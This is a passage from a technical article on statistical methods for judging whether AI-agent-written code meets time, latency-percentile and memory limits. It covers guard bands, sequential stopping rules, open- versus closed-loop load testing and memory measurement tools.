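With the cut-off at the limit, the chance of a wrong verdict on a program d milliseconds away from it is Φ(−√n × d/σ). This equals 5% when √n × d/σ is 1.645, so the checker needs

n = (1.645 × σ/d)²

runs, rounded up. For joins 20 ms from the limit, this is (1.645 × 25/20)² = 4.2, or 5 runs. For joins 5 ms away, it is 67.7, or 68 runs.

Stray slow runs affect the median less than the mean, but the median needs more runs if the noise follows a bell curve. It needs 7 runs instead of 5 when the true time is 20 ms from the limit, and about 107 instead of 68 when it is 5 ms away.

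Le and colleagues followed a common rule of thumb and ran everything 30 times. With 25 ms of noise, the mean of 30 runs can be used to judge programs at least 7.5 ms from the limit with an error of 5%. This is far more precise than necessary for a join that takes 400 ms, but not precise enough for one that takes 495 ms.

If one kind of error matters more than the other, the checker can allow them different rates. Let D be the distance between a program that should pass and one that should fail, and let z₁ and z₂ be the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to the two error rates. Then

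n = ((z₁ + z₂) × σ/D)².

Suppose we want the 480 ms join to fail at most 1% of the time (z₁ = 2.33) and the 520 ms join to pass at most 10% of the time (z₂ = 1.28). Meeting both limits takes 6 runs. With a cut-off of 505 ms, the 480 ms join then fails 0.7% of the time and the 520 ms join passes 7% of the time.

### Guard bands and the two risks

With the cut-off at the limit, a program just under 500 ms fails half the time, no matter how many times the checker runs it. The OIML guide calls this rule simple acceptance or shared risk, because the maker and buyer both bear the consequences of wrong verdicts. The rule suits measurements that are precise compared with the tolerance. One scheme in the guide for verifying measuring instruments allows the rule only if the uncertainty, taken as two standard errors, is at most a third of the largest error the instrument is allowed.

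The width of a guard band depends on the standard error, which is 25/√5 = 11.2 ms for the mean of 5 runs. A cut-off of 500 + 1.645 × 11.2 = 518.4 ms keeps false violations to 5% for a join just under the limit, and a cut-off of 481.6 ms keeps false passes to 5% for a join just over it. The table shows each join's chance of passing.

| True value | Cut-off 481.6 ms | Cut-off 500 ms | Cut-off 518.4 ms |
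|---|---|---|---|
| 480 ms | 56% | 96% | 99.97% |
| Practically 500 ms | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 520 ms | 0.03% | 3.7% | 44% |

The generous cut-off passes the 520 ms join 44% of the time, and the strict one fails the 480 ms join just as often. More runs narrow the guard band and make both errors less common. With 20 runs, a cut-off of 509.2 ms wrongly fails a join just under the limit at most 5% of the time and passes the 520 ms join only 2.7% of the time.

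The OIML guide calls the strict version guarded acceptance and the generous one guarded rejection. In its example of guarded rejection, police enforce a speed limit of 100 km/h with a radar device that has a standard deviation of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue a ticket only if the measured speed is at least 107 km/h. The same margin of 3.09 standard errors would put the join's cut-off at about 535 ms after five runs.

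ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), written for accredited laboratories, lists guard bands for several levels of risk. The risk that an item that passes actually breaks the limit is below 2.5% with a strict guard band of two standard errors (22 ms for five runs) and below 0.16% with one of three standard errors.

These figures assume that the laboratory knows little about the item beforehand. A checker often knows something about the agent's programs, and this can change the figures a lot. Suppose 95% of an agent's joins have a true value of 480 ms and 5% have one of 520 ms. A 520 ms join is about five times as likely as a 480 ms join to produce a five-run mean of 505 ms. But there are 19 times as many 480 ms joins, so 79% of the joins with that reading comply.

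The checker should apply the same cut-off to every agent, including those with a good record. Otherwise, two identical programs could get different verdicts because different agents wrote them. An agent's record is still useful for interpreting a list of declared violations.

### Meets, breaks or undecided

A checker that doesn't have to answer yes or no can use both guarded cut-offs at once. It calculates the interval

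mean ± 1.645 × σ/√n

and reports that the program meets the limit if the whole interval is below 500 ms, that it breaks the limit if the whole interval is above, and that the result is undecided otherwise. This is a 90% confidence interval, which leaves a 5% risk on each side. After five runs, a mean of 475 ms gives an interval from 457 to 493 ms, so the join meets the limit. A mean of 490 ms gives an interval from 472 to 508 ms, and the verdict is undecided.

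Wrong verdicts become rare, but many programs get no verdict at first. With five runs, the 480 ms join is judged "meets" 56% of the time, "undecided" 44% of the time and "breaks" almost never. A join right at the limit is judged "undecided" 90% of the time.

ISO's *Statistical methods* (2022), an international standard for checking conformity, also compares an uncertainty interval with the limit and allows an inconclusive result. It recommends a second stage of measurement when the first is inconclusive, but gives no other rule for handling such a result. The second stage makes a marginally compliant item more likely to pass, but also slightly raises the chance that a marginal violator passes. ILAC instead allows laboratories to split the undecided zone at the limit, so that a mean of 490 ms would be a "conditional pass" and one of 510 ms a "conditional fail". These labels show which side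 of the limit the mean is on, which a plain "undecided" does not, though readers may well forget the word "conditional".

In SWE-Opt, Sarıkayak and colleagues label an inconclusive speed comparison "not measurable" if too few of its workloads give stable timings, and "no signal" if enough workloads are stable but none shows a change of at least twice the noise. A limit check should keep these cases apart too. If the limit is 500 ms, intervals of 350 to 650 ms and 495 to 505 ms both leave the result undecided, but the first means that the measurement failed, while the second means that the program is very close to the limit.

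Close results are common in agent-written code. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) measured the running time and instruction counts of correct patches from four frontier models and the original developers. Patches for the same issue differed by a statistically distinguishable amount in at most 42% of 262 cases. The study compared patches with each other, and its workload was ordinary correctness tests. More demanding inputs might reveal more differences.

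Whether doubt should count for or against the code depends on what the verdict is for. Phillips and Krystek (2014), in *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis*, call the choice of decision rule a business decision because it depends on what each kind of error costs. A team about to deploy the join in a system that fails at 500 ms should accept only "meets". A researcher claiming that an agent broke its limit should have to show "breaks", for the same reason that the police need a reading of 107 km/h.

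Someone who only wants the compliance rate has no reason to count undecided joins as either passes or failures. It is better to report the rate as a range. If 34 of 50 joins meet the limit, 6 break it and 10 are undecided, the rate lies between 68% and 88%, apart from the small risk of wrong verdicts. Dropping the undecided joins would give 85%, but it would leave out the programs closest to the limit.

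The checker should try to reduce the uncertainty with more runs before deciding which side it counts against. Those runs take machine time, and only the checker can order them. The checker should also choose the pass/fail rule before it sees any timings. ILAC expects laboratories and customers to agree on the rule before measurement, because the same result can pass with one guard band and fail with another.

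### Stopping once the answer is clear

Giving every join 68 runs would waste most of them, since a 400 ms join is clearly under the limit after a few. Recalculating the interval after every run and stopping as soon as it excludes 500 ms would use fewer runs, but it raises the chance of a wrong verdict. Noise can move the interval to the wrong side of the limit at any check, and the checker would stop the first time that happened.

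*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the chance of at least one false alarm when two equally good treatments are compared repeatedly at the 5% level. The chance is 14% with 5 looks at the data, 19% with 10 and 37% with 100, and it approaches 100% as the number of looks grows. If a join's true time is exactly at the 500 ms limit, ten looks at an ordinary 95% interval would therefore exclude 500 ms at least once 19% of the time. By symmetry, half of these exclusions are on the high side, so the rate of false violations is about 9.5%, instead of 2.5% with a single look.

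Repeated testing is especially likely to produce false positives when samples are small. Szucs (2016), in *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N*, simulated a million data sets with no real effect, starting with six values each and testing again after every new value. The share with at least one false positive passed 10% by the tenth value and 15% by the sixteenth.

The simplest correction is to fix the number of looks in advance and use a wider interval at each. For five equally spaced looks, Pocock's method uses a 1.58% level at each look instead of 5%, which widens the interval from ±1.96 to ±2.41 standard errors. For ten looks, the level is 1.06%.

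Another design, by O'Brien and Fleming, is very strict at first and relaxes later. As *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains, it stops when a running total passes a fixed value. For the join, the checker would subtract 500 ms from each timing and add up the results. It would check the total after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 runs, and stop if the total had reached 255 ms in either direction.

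The table compares how far the intervals extend on each side of the mean, with a noise of 25 ms and a total error of 5%. The last column is for a method that allows checking the results after every run.

| Runs so far | Ordinary interval, one look only | Pocock, 5 looks | O'Brien–Fleming, 5 looks | Any number of looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.9 ms | 27.0 ms | 51.0 ms | 36.9 ms |
| 10 | 15.5 ms | 19.1 ms | 25.5 ms | 24.5 ms |
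| 15 | 12.7 ms | 15.6 ms | 17.0 ms | 19.7 ms |
| 20 | 11.0 ms | 13.5 ms | 12.8 ms | 17.0 ms |
| 25 | 9.8 ms | 12.1 ms | 10.2 ms | 15.2 ms |

A 440 ms join passes at the first look 99.8% of the time with Pocock's design, but only 79% with O'Brien and Fleming's. But O'Brien and Fleming's last interval is almost as narrow as the ordinary one. Pocock's design therefore saves more time if most joins are far from the limit, and O'Brien and Fleming's is better if many are close.

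The last column comes from a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true mean at once with a stated probability. Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, give a formula that doesn't require bell-shaped noise. After n timings, the interval extends on each side of the mean by

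s × √( 2(nρ² + 1)/(n²ρ²) × ln(√(nρ² + 1)/α) ),

where s is the standard deviation of the timings so far, α is the total error rate, and ρ is a constant that the checker picks beforehand. A ρ of 0.6, as in the table, makes the interval tightest relative to an ordinary one at around 25 runs. The checker can look after every run and stop whenever it likes. The formula is only reliable for large samples, so its first rows in the table are optimistic. For bell-shaped noise with an unknown standard deviation, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance*, derive versions that hold at any sample size.

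If a join's running time is right at the limit, the checker could keep measuring forever, so it needs a second reason to stop. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) suggests stopping when the interval is so narrow that any remaining difference doesn't matter in practice. With a 500 ms limit, the checker could report "within 10 ms of the limit" once the interval fits between 490 and 510 ms.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, builds this indifference into the rule. To tell 495 ms joins from 505 ms joins with error rates of 5%, the checker adds up the differences from 500 ms and stops when the total reaches +184 or −184 ms. A join at 495 or 505 ms then needs roughly 35 runs on average, about half the 68 of the fixed plan. A join at exactly 500 ms needs about 60 runs on average and sometimes far more. With independent timings the test does end eventually,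 although *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* warns that it may never end if the truth lies between the two values. The checker can prevent very long tests by setting a maximum number of runs, after which the verdict is "undecided".

### Skewed noise and small samples

All these figures assume bell-shaped noise, but real timings often have a long tail of slow runs. Suppose a join takes 480 ms in 90% of runs and 780 ms in the rest. Its median is 480 ms and its mean is 510 ms, so it would meet a 500 ms limit on the median but exceed the same limit on the mean.

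The checker should combine repeated runs with the same statistic that the limit uses. If the limit is on the median, the median of five runs reports a false violation 0.9% of the time. The mean of five reports one 41% of the time, because a single slow run is enough to raise it to 540 ms, which is over the limit. If the limit is on the mean, the median of five passes the same program 99% of the time, although its true mean is over the limit.

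Averaging five runs isn't enough even to check the limit on the mean. In 59% of cases all five runs take 480 ms, and the interval around their mean has almost no width. The checker would then report "meets" with high confidence because none of the runs hit the condition that makes the join slow. With 30 runs, the chance of missing that condition falls to 4%.

For a limit on the median, the checker can count the runs that finish under the limit, which requires no assumptions about the shape of the noise. If a join's median is 500 ms or more, each run has at most a 50% chance of finishing under 500 ms. The chance that five out of five runs do so is then at most 3.2%, and the chance that at least seven out of eight do so is at most 3.6%, so either result justifies a verdict of "meets".

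Dropping outliers is riskier. SWE-Opt removes timings that are too many median absolute deviations from the median. The median absolute deviation is the typical distance from the median, which is 5 ms for the earlier timings of 480, 485, 490, 495 and 600 ms. A common version of the rule drops any timing more than 3 × 1.48 median absolute deviations from the median, here about 22 ms. This removes the 600 ms run, so the mean falls from 510 to 487.5 ms, and a join that failed a 500 ms limit on the mean now passes.

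Trimming does less harm in SWE-Opt, where Sarıkayak and colleagues trim the timings of both the old and the new code. A fixed limit of 500 ms doesn't change when the checker trims the timings, so trimming usually favours a pass, because slow outliers are more common than fast ones. The FDA doesn't let firms discard a result from a precise chemical test merely because it is extreme. A checker could likewise exclude a run only if a log shows a cause outside the program, such as a backup job that started during the run. It should look for such causes in fast runs as well as slow ones.

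The factor 1.645 is too small if the checker has to estimate σ from the same few runs. SWE-Opt's intervals have the same problem. With five runs, code that is exactly at the limit is then marked as a violation 8.8% of the time instead of 5%. If the estimated noise is 25 ms, switching to the t factor of 2.13 moves the five-run cut-off from 518.4 to 523.8 ms. The OIML guide uses the same correction for a steroid test in farm animals. The laboratory estimates its noise from ten samples, and the cut-off for a limit of 2.00 micrograms per litre is 2.37.

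A checker with 200 joins can estimate the noise better by pooling their measurements. If all the joins have about the same percentage noise, five runs of each give 800 independent pieces of information about that noise instead of four, and the factor returns to about 1.65. That assumption needs to be checked, because a join that triggers garbage collection may be much noisier than the others.

### Several limits or inputs at once

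A join may have to meet a time limit on each of ten inputs. If its time is just under the limit on all ten and each check has a 5% chance of reporting a false violation, the chance of at least one false violation is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Szucs gives the same figure for ten independent significance tests, and 23% for five. To hold the total to 5%, the checker can allow each input a tenth of that, or 0.5%. This raises the factor from 1.645 to 2.58 and the five-run cut-off from 518.4 to 528.8 ms.

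Only the verdict "breaks" needs this correction. A join that breaks the limit on one of the ten inputs gets "meets" overall only if it gets "meets" on that input, and the chance of that is at most 5% without any adjustment. The strict cut-off can therefore stay at 481.6 ms. However, joins that meet the limit on every input will often not get "meets" overall. A join that takes 480 ms on every input has a 56% chance of "meets" on each one, but only a 0.3% chance on all ten. Requiring "meets" on all ten inputs therefore calls for many more runs per input.

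Checking 200 joins against one limit is different because each join gets its own verdict. If all of them were just under the limit, the generous cut-off would still produce about ten false violations. A handful of violations among many borderline programs is therefore weak evidence that the agent ever broke its limit. False violations also distort comparisons between prompt versions.

### Bias and the number of runs

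Repeating a measurement doesn't remove bias, so more runs can make a wrong verdict more likely. On a machine that runs 5% slow, the timings of the 480 ms join centre on 504 ms. With the cut-off at the limit, the join fails 56% of the time with one run, 64% with five and 95% with a hundred.

The OIML guide assumes that the laboratory has already corrected all significant known biases, for instance by measuring a reference. Some doubt about the correction always remains. If the machine could still be off by up to 10 ms in either direction, the checker should widen the interval by 10 ms on each side, and joins with true values between 490 and 510 ms will usually stay undecided even after a thousand runs. The noise part of the interval shrinks to 10 ms after about 17 runs. After that, calibrating the machine better will usually help more than running the join again.

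## Checking latency percentiles

In the checks so far, each program had one true time for a given input. A service that answers many users has a range of response times, and its limit may be a percentile, such as "99% of requests under 200 ms". Suppose the agent has to write a service that looks up customers' orders within this limit.

The mean latency can't show whether the service complies, because averaging hides the slowest requests. A version that takes 150 ms for every request meets the limit. One that takes 50 ms for 97% of requests and 400 ms for the other 3% breaks it, even though its mean is only 60.5 ms.

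Comparing the measured 99th percentile with the 200 ms limit is unreliable in a small sample, because the percentile depends on one or two requests. It is the slowest request in a sample of 50 and the second slowest in a sample of 100. If 2% of a service's requests are too slow, a sample of 100 still has a 40% chance of containing at most one of them, in which case the service passes.

### Counting slow requests

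It is easier to count. The limit allows at most 1% of requests to take 200 ms or more, so the checker can label each request fast or slow and ignore the exact time. If the requests are independent and 1% of them are slow, the chance that n requests include no slow one is 0.99ⁿ. A service that breaks the limit has an even lower chance. To declare compliance with 95% confidence, the checker needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07,

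which means 299 requests, all of them fast. If one request is slow, the checker has to add the chance of exactly one:

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

With one slow request allowed, the smallest n that satisfies this inequality is 473. Allowing two slow requests adds a third term, n(n − 1)/2 × 0.01² × 0.99ⁿ⁻², and raises n to 628. For a limit on the 99.9th percentile with no slow requests allowed, 0.999 replaces 0.99 and n is 2,995.

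To test for a violation, the checker computes the probability that a service with exactly 1% slow requests would produce at least as many slow requests as were observed. If that probability is 5% or less, the verdict is "breaks". Counts that satisfy neither this rule nor the rule for meeting the limit are undecided, as in the three-way verdicts on single programs.

| Limit | Requests | Slow requests for "meets" | Undecided | Slow requests for "breaks" |
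|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 0 | 1 to 6 | 7 or more |
| 99% | 473 | at most 1 | 2 to 9 | 10 or more |
| 99% | 628 | at most 2 | 3 to 11 | 12 or more |
| 99% | 10,000 | at most 83 | 84 to 117 | 118 or more |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 0 | 1 to 6 | 7 or more |

These are minimum sample sizes, and good services will often fail to get "meets" with so few requests. A service with 0.5% slow requests, half of what the limit allows, has only a 22% chance of having no slow requests among 299. The test needs about 3,100 requests to give this service a 95% chance of "meets". The checker also has to choose the number of requests in advance. If it starts with 299 and extends the test to 473 and then 628 whenever there are too many slow requests, a service just over the limit gets "meets" about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

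*Lancet* (Kogias, Mallon and Bugnion, 2019), which presents a tool for measuring latency, gives an equivalent method in milliseconds. If you sort 10,000 independent latencies from lowest to highest, the true 99th percentile lies between the 9,880th and the 9,921st with 95% confidence. The service meets the limit if the 9,921st is under 200 ms and breaks it if the 9,880th is 200 ms or more. These rules are equivalent to cut-offs of 79 and 121 slow requests, which are slightly stricter than those in the table because the method allows a 2.5% risk on each side instead of 5%.

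Some tests need far larger samples. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), which describes an industry test of systems that run machine-learning models, calculates 262,742 queries for a 99th-percentile limit. It uses the formula for the size of an opinion poll,

queries = 2.576² × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0005²,

where 2.576 corresponds to 99% confidence and 0.0005 is the margin of error, a twentieth of the permitted 1%. A system's score in the server test is the highest request rate at which it still meets the limit. Participants therefore have every reason to run their systems right at the limit, where a few hundred queries would settle nothing.

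The same formula gives about 2.65 million queries for a 99.9% limit. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025) uses 99.9% for safety-critical driving tasks as a compromise, because it captures irregular delays while keeping a run to about a day rather than weeks.

### How the client sends its requests

The simplest test client runs in a closed loop, where it sends a request, waits for the reply, records the time and then sends the next request. An open-loop client sends requests on a schedule, whether or not earlier replies have arrived.

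Suppose the order service normally replies in 20 ms and can work on many requests at once, but it freezes for 5 seconds during a 100-second test. Both clients try to send a request every 100 ms. The open-loop client sends all 1,000, and 49 of them take more than 200 ms because they arrive during the freeze. The closed-loop client sends one request at the start of the freeze and waits for the reply before sending another, so it records 950 requests, only one of them slow. The service passes the counting rule on the closed-loop client's data, although 4.9% of the scheduled requests would have been too slow.

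Tene (2013) describes this error in *Coordinated Omission*, a post to a discussion group, with an example from a test of a logging library. Each thread made a call about once a millisecond. One set of 5 million measurements included ten calls of 536 ms, each of which kept its thread from making about 535 others. Adding the 5,350 missing calls puts the 99.95th percentile at 268 ms or more. The missing calls were the ones that would have been slow, so leaving them out did more harm than leaving out calls at random, which would have had little effect.

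How much a closed-loop test understates high latency percentiles depends on the service and the load. In an example by Brooker (2023) with two very different response times, a closed-loop test understates the 99th percentile by a factor of at least 25. In *Treadmill*, Zhang, Meisner and colleagues measured a data-caching server at 80% load and found that a closed-loop tool understated the 99th percentile by more than a factor of two.

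The kind of client also affects the mean. Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter (2006), in *Open Versus Closed*, compared the two kinds at equal server load and found that mean response times could be ten or more times as long with an open loop. With 50 closed-loop users, at most 50 requests can be waiting at once, while an open loop has no such limit. Adding closed-loop users narrows the gap slowly. When the work per request varied a lot, response times were still much shorter with 1,000 closed-loop users than with an open loop.

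For existing data, Tene suggests filling in the missing measurements by assuming that requests would have continued at their normal interval. Martin Thompson objected in the same discussion that this gives the best case, because the missing requests would also have lengthened the queue and might have overwhelmed the system. It is better to send those requests during the test and measure each one's latency from its scheduled time, so that any delay in sending it is included.

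The arrival pattern of requests also affects latency. Suppose each request needs exactly 10 ms of work and the service handles one at a time. If a request arrives every 12.5 ms, none has to wait. If requests arrive at random at the same average rate, they wait 20 ms on average, because some arrive close together. MLPerf's server test uses random arrivals, and so do Zhang and colleagues, who cite measurements from Google's clusters. The prompt should therefore state the arrival pattern and the rate, for example "50 requests per second at random times".

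An overloaded client causes the opposite error. Requests and replies queue inside the client, so the service looks slower than it is. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by spreading the load over several lightly used client machines.

A closed loop is correct if real users also wait for each response before sending the next request, as when a single script sends each lookup after the last one finishes. Websites often fall between open and closed, since visitors arrive independently but wait for one page before requesting the next. Schroeder and colleagues' rule of thumb is to treat such a site as open if visitors make about five requests or fewer each, and as closed if they make ten or more.

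### Slow requests come in bunches

All 49 slow requests in the example came from one freeze. If the service freezes every 100 seconds, it breaks the limit. If it freezes once a day, it meets the limit, because 49 requests are a tiny fraction of the day's 864,000. A single 100-second test can't distinguish these cases, even with a perfect client, because it contains only one freeze.

The counting rule assumes that requests are independent, but a garbage collection pause delays every request that arrives during it, and a slow request in a queue delays those behind it. Suppose slow requests come in runs of ten and make up just over 1% of the total. The chance of seeing none in 299 consecutive requests is then about 73%, compared with 5% if requests were independent. The checker needs about 2,990 requests, ten times as many, to bring that chance back down to 5%.

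Kogias and colleagues deal with this by using only a sample of the requests. Their tool starts with a random one in five, tests whether the latencies of neighbouring samples are still correlated, and samples a smaller share until they aren't. At one in twenty, 10,000 samples take about 200,000 requests. If the tool can't get a sound result within its allowed number of attempts, it reports "N/A" with the reasons. Sampling fewer requests works well for short queues, but if no freeze happens during a test, the results won't show that freezes occur.

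Another method is to divide the test into blocks of time much longer than any bunch of slow requests and treat each block's share of slow requests as one measurement. For example, suppose a test has 20 one-minute blocks of 3,000 requests each, with an average of 0.6% slow and a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points between blocks. The standard error is 0.8/√20, or 0.18 points, and the one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.6 + 1.73 × 0.18 = 0.91%, so the service narrowly meets the limit. Treating all 60,000 requests as independent would give an upper bound of 0.65%, which is far too low. The test also needs enough blocks to include several bad ones, because the formula is unreliable if a single block contains nearly all the slow requests.

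As with single programs, longer tests don't remove differences between restarts. Zhang and colleagues ran the same load test four times, restarting the server each time. The 99th percentile settled in every run after enough samples, but at values 15% to 67% away from the average of the four. They therefore advise restarting many times and combining the results.

A limit check should combine the shares of slow requests from each run, because averaging percentiles can mislead. For example, if the 99th percentile is 100 ms after one restart and 280 ms after another, the average is 190 ms, which looks compliant with a 200 ms limit. But if no requests took longer than 200 ms in the first run and 5% did in the second, then 2.5% of all requests were too slow, assuming both runs had the same number of requests. A 99th-percentile limit allows only 1%.

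The limit should also specify whether it applies to each restart or to all of them together. Suppose 4% of requests are slow after two restarts and 0.1% are slow after eight others. With equal traffic after each restart, 0.88% of all requests are slow, so the service meets a combined limit of 1%. But after either of the two bad restarts, 4% of users' requests will be slow until someone restarts the service.

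### Measuring latency in a microservice benchmark

*Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* tests agents on microservice applications, which are made up of small programs that call each other over a network. Its 65 tasks use seven open-source applications. The researchers first fixed existing performance problems to create a reference version, then added known faults to create the degraded version that the agent has to improve.

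After the agent finishes, the test software rebuilds the application in fresh containers on a dedicated server. It sends a fixed mix of request types at a fixed rate, with a 90-second warm-up and then three measurements. The result is the average of the three mean latencies, which determines the score:

score = 100 × (degraded − agent's) / (degraded − reference).

Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 100 count as 100. In one banking task, the degraded version took 13.81 ms, the reference 9.22 ms and the agent's version 9.04 ms. This gives the agent's version a score of 103.9, which counts as 100. The reference ranged from 9.05 to 9.39 ms between runs, so the agent's version may not really be faster.

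A task with a media application shows why the load matters. The added faults made every request hold a single shared lock during five cache reads. An agent noticed the reads, judged that they took little time and left them alone. Many simultaneous requests queued for the lock, which would not have happened with a client sending one request at a time. Under this load, the faults had raised the mean latency from 30 ms to 4,261 ms, and it was 5,952 ms after the agent's other edits.

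The load, warm-up and dedicated server would also work for checking a percentile limit. Collecting enough requests needn't be a problem either, since the banking application handled about 25 per second. At that rate, 3,100 requests would take about two minutes, or longer if slow requests come in bunches.

The scoring is unsuitable, however, because a mean can't show how many requests were slow. The mean also leaves out requests that time out, which the software counts as errors. The software rejects a program only if its error rate is more than one percentage point above the degraded version's. A 99% limit allows only 1% of requests to be slow, so timeouts alone could use up the whole allowance without causing a rejection. The three measurements also use the same deployment, so they can't show differences between restarts.

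These choices matter less for the benchmark's purpose, since most successful agents improved the mean by a wide margin. To check a limit such as "99% of requests under 200 ms", a checker could keep the same load but record every request's latency from its scheduled time, count timeouts as slow, and redeploy the application about ten times. If users depend on every type of request, the checker should also report each type separately, because a type that makes up 0.8% of the traffic could take 2 seconds every time without breaking the overall limit.

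## Checking memory limits

A service that answers 99% of its requests on time can still run out of memory and crash. Repeated memory readings usually vary less than timings. When Rua and colleagues submitted each program to LeetCode five times, the highest memory reading was typically 1.05 times the lowest and never more than 1.07 times, a far smaller spread than for the timings. The harder problem is that "memory use" can mean several quantities, and a program may be under the limit on one and over it on another.

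### What each tool counts

Beyer and colleagues want to know the least memory a program could run with and still give the same result. They therefore measure the peak size of all the memory pages (small fixed-size blocks) that take up system resources, which many common tools don't report.

| Figure | What it counts | What it misses or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Python's tracemalloc | Memory that Python code requests after tracing starts | Misses earlier data, child processes and compiled libraries that don't report their memory |
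| Address space | All the addresses a process has reserved | Adds memory the process has never used |
| Peak resident memory | The most memory one process has held in RAM at once | Misses child processes and pages moved to disk |
| Control group | All memory charged to a group of processes | Adds file cache, which the system can discard |

The size of a program's address space can greatly overstate its memory use because Linux assigns physical memory only when the program first writes to it. For example, a program can reserve 2 GB and use 50 MB. A control group is a Linux feature that tracks a set of processes together, and containers use it for their limits. Child processes join their parent's group automatically, and a page shared by several processes counts only once.

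The older command ulimit is a poor substitute. It limits the address space or the heap (the area for data created while the program runs) of each process separately, so a program with ten child processes could use ten times the limit. If one process exceeds the limit, the system kills only that process, and the program may start it again.

All these figures can describe a peak, but Sarıkayak and colleagues also report a time-weighted average. If m(t) is the memory in use at time t, m₀ the amount before the call and T the length of the call, then

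time-weighted use = (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ max(0, m(t) − m₀) dt.

Suppose a 450 ms join adds 100 MB for 45 ms and 30 MB the rest of the time. Its peak is 100 MB above the starting level, and its time-weighted average is 37 MB above it. The average helps to estimate how much memory a program ties up on a shared machine, but it can't show whether the program fits under a cap. A program can also lower its average by running longer. If the same join held no extra memory for another 450 ms before exiting, its average would fall by half. In SWE-Opt, the patch that cut peak memory by a factor of about 16 cut time-weighted use by a factor of more than 460 on the largest inputs.

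### One join, six readings

Suppose the interpreter and both tables take up 180 MB before the join starts, and the join adds 100 MB as above. When memory use peaks, the join also has a child process, which shares the original 180 MB and holds 15 MB of its own. The join has also written a 25 MB temporary file, and the system keeps a copy in its file cache. The limit is 300 MB.

| Measurement | Reading | Verdict |
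|---|---|---|
| Time-weighted use above the starting level | 37 MB | Meets |
| tracemalloc, started just before the call | 100 MB | Meets |
| Peak resident memory of the main process | 280 MB | Meets |
| Resident memory of both processes, added up | 475 MB | Breaks |
| Control group peak, no cap | 320 MB | Breaks |
| Control group with a hard cap of 300 MB | Finishes | Meets |

The sum of 475 MB is wrong however the limit is interpreted, because it counts the shared 180 MB twice. The last two rows come from the same tool but differ because the system keeps the cached file in memory when there is no cap. Under a cap, the system drops part of the cache and the join continues, since the two processes need only 295 MB.

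The join's full limit covers "the whole process, including the interpreter and both input tables", which rules out the first two rows but doesn't mention child processes or file cache. A better wording would be "the process and any processes it starts, not counting file cache that the system can discard". Under that wording, the join meets the limit with 5 MB to spare.

Units can cause a similar error. In the container tool Docker, a limit of "300m" means 300 MiB, which is 314.6 MB, so a join that needs 310 MB would pass a check meant to enforce 300 MB.

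### Why the peak varies between runs

Python frees most objects as soon as nothing refers to them, but objects that refer to each other in a circle stay in memory until the garbage collector runs. If a join leaves 40 MB of such objects behind, its peak memory use depends on whether the collector runs before or after the next large allocation.

Rua and colleagues took five memory readings of solutions to 20 problems in each of seven languages. A single reading typically differed from the mean by between 0.1% and 1%, depending on the language. Outliers were larger in C# and Java, where 95% of readings were within 7% and 5.7% of the mean respectively, compared with 2% or less in the other languages. At a 300 MB limit, a 7% difference is 21 MB. For most languages, a few readings are therefore enough unless the program is very close to its limit. The decision rules are the same as for timings.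 Since the join's limit covers every call, the highest reading is the one to compare with the limit.

Some runtimes also use more memory when the machine has more. By default, the most widely used Java virtual machine lets its heap grow to about a quarter of the memory it detects, and it may delay garbage collection while the heap has room. A program with 200 MB of data in use might peak at 400 MB on a small machine and 900 MB on a large one. Neither figure is the smallest amount the program could run with, which the checker can find only by running it under lower and lower caps.

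Memory allocators, which hand out memory within a process, often keep freed pages for reuse instead of returning them to the system, so resident memory may stay high after the program has deleted its data. The operating system's peak figure also covers the whole life of the process. If generating the test tables briefly takes 350 MB, the peak will be at least 350 MB, however little the join needs. The checker should generate the tables in a separate process, then load them into the one being measured.

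Threads add variation in peak memory between runs because their individual peaks may or may not coincide. Four threads that each briefly need 40 MB can raise the total by 40 to 160 MB. A program that stays under the limit in ten runs may exceed it in the eleventh if all four threads peak together.

Finally, a tool that reads a program's memory use at intervals can miss short peaks and so understate its peak use. If it takes a reading every 100 ms and the peak lasts 20 ms, it has a 20% chance of catching the peak in one run and an 89% chance of catching it at least once in ten. More frequent readings catch more peaks but slow the program down. Adding up memory across several processes causes further errors, because a child process may end before the tool has read its memory. Control groups and tracemalloc avoid missing peaks between readings by keeping a running record of the peak.

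tracemalloc slows the program too, and its records take up memory of their own. SWE-Opt therefore measures time and memory in separate calls, and *PerfArena* uses separate passes even though it reads only the operating system's peak figure.

### When the runtime hides the program

Peak memory didn't separate the 13 models on *PerfArena*'s 99 LeetCode problems. Rua and colleagues compared the models' solutions in pairs, and every model won between 49% and 51% of its comparisons on memory. Win rates on speed ranged from 39% to 62%. The differences in memory use between models were not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

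Rua and colleagues suggest this is probably because the language runtime takes up most of the memory in these small tests. Suppose the runtime needs 40 MB and two Java solutions need 1 MB and 3 MB. The totals are 41 and 43 MB, a difference of 5%. *PerfArena* treats Java readings within 8.1% of each other as a tie, so these two would tie even though one uses three times as much memory as the other, not counting the runtime. On the ten larger programs, GPT-6 Astra did win 65% of its comparisons, but only 5 of the 78 pairs of models differed significantly, and ten tasks are too few to conclude much more.

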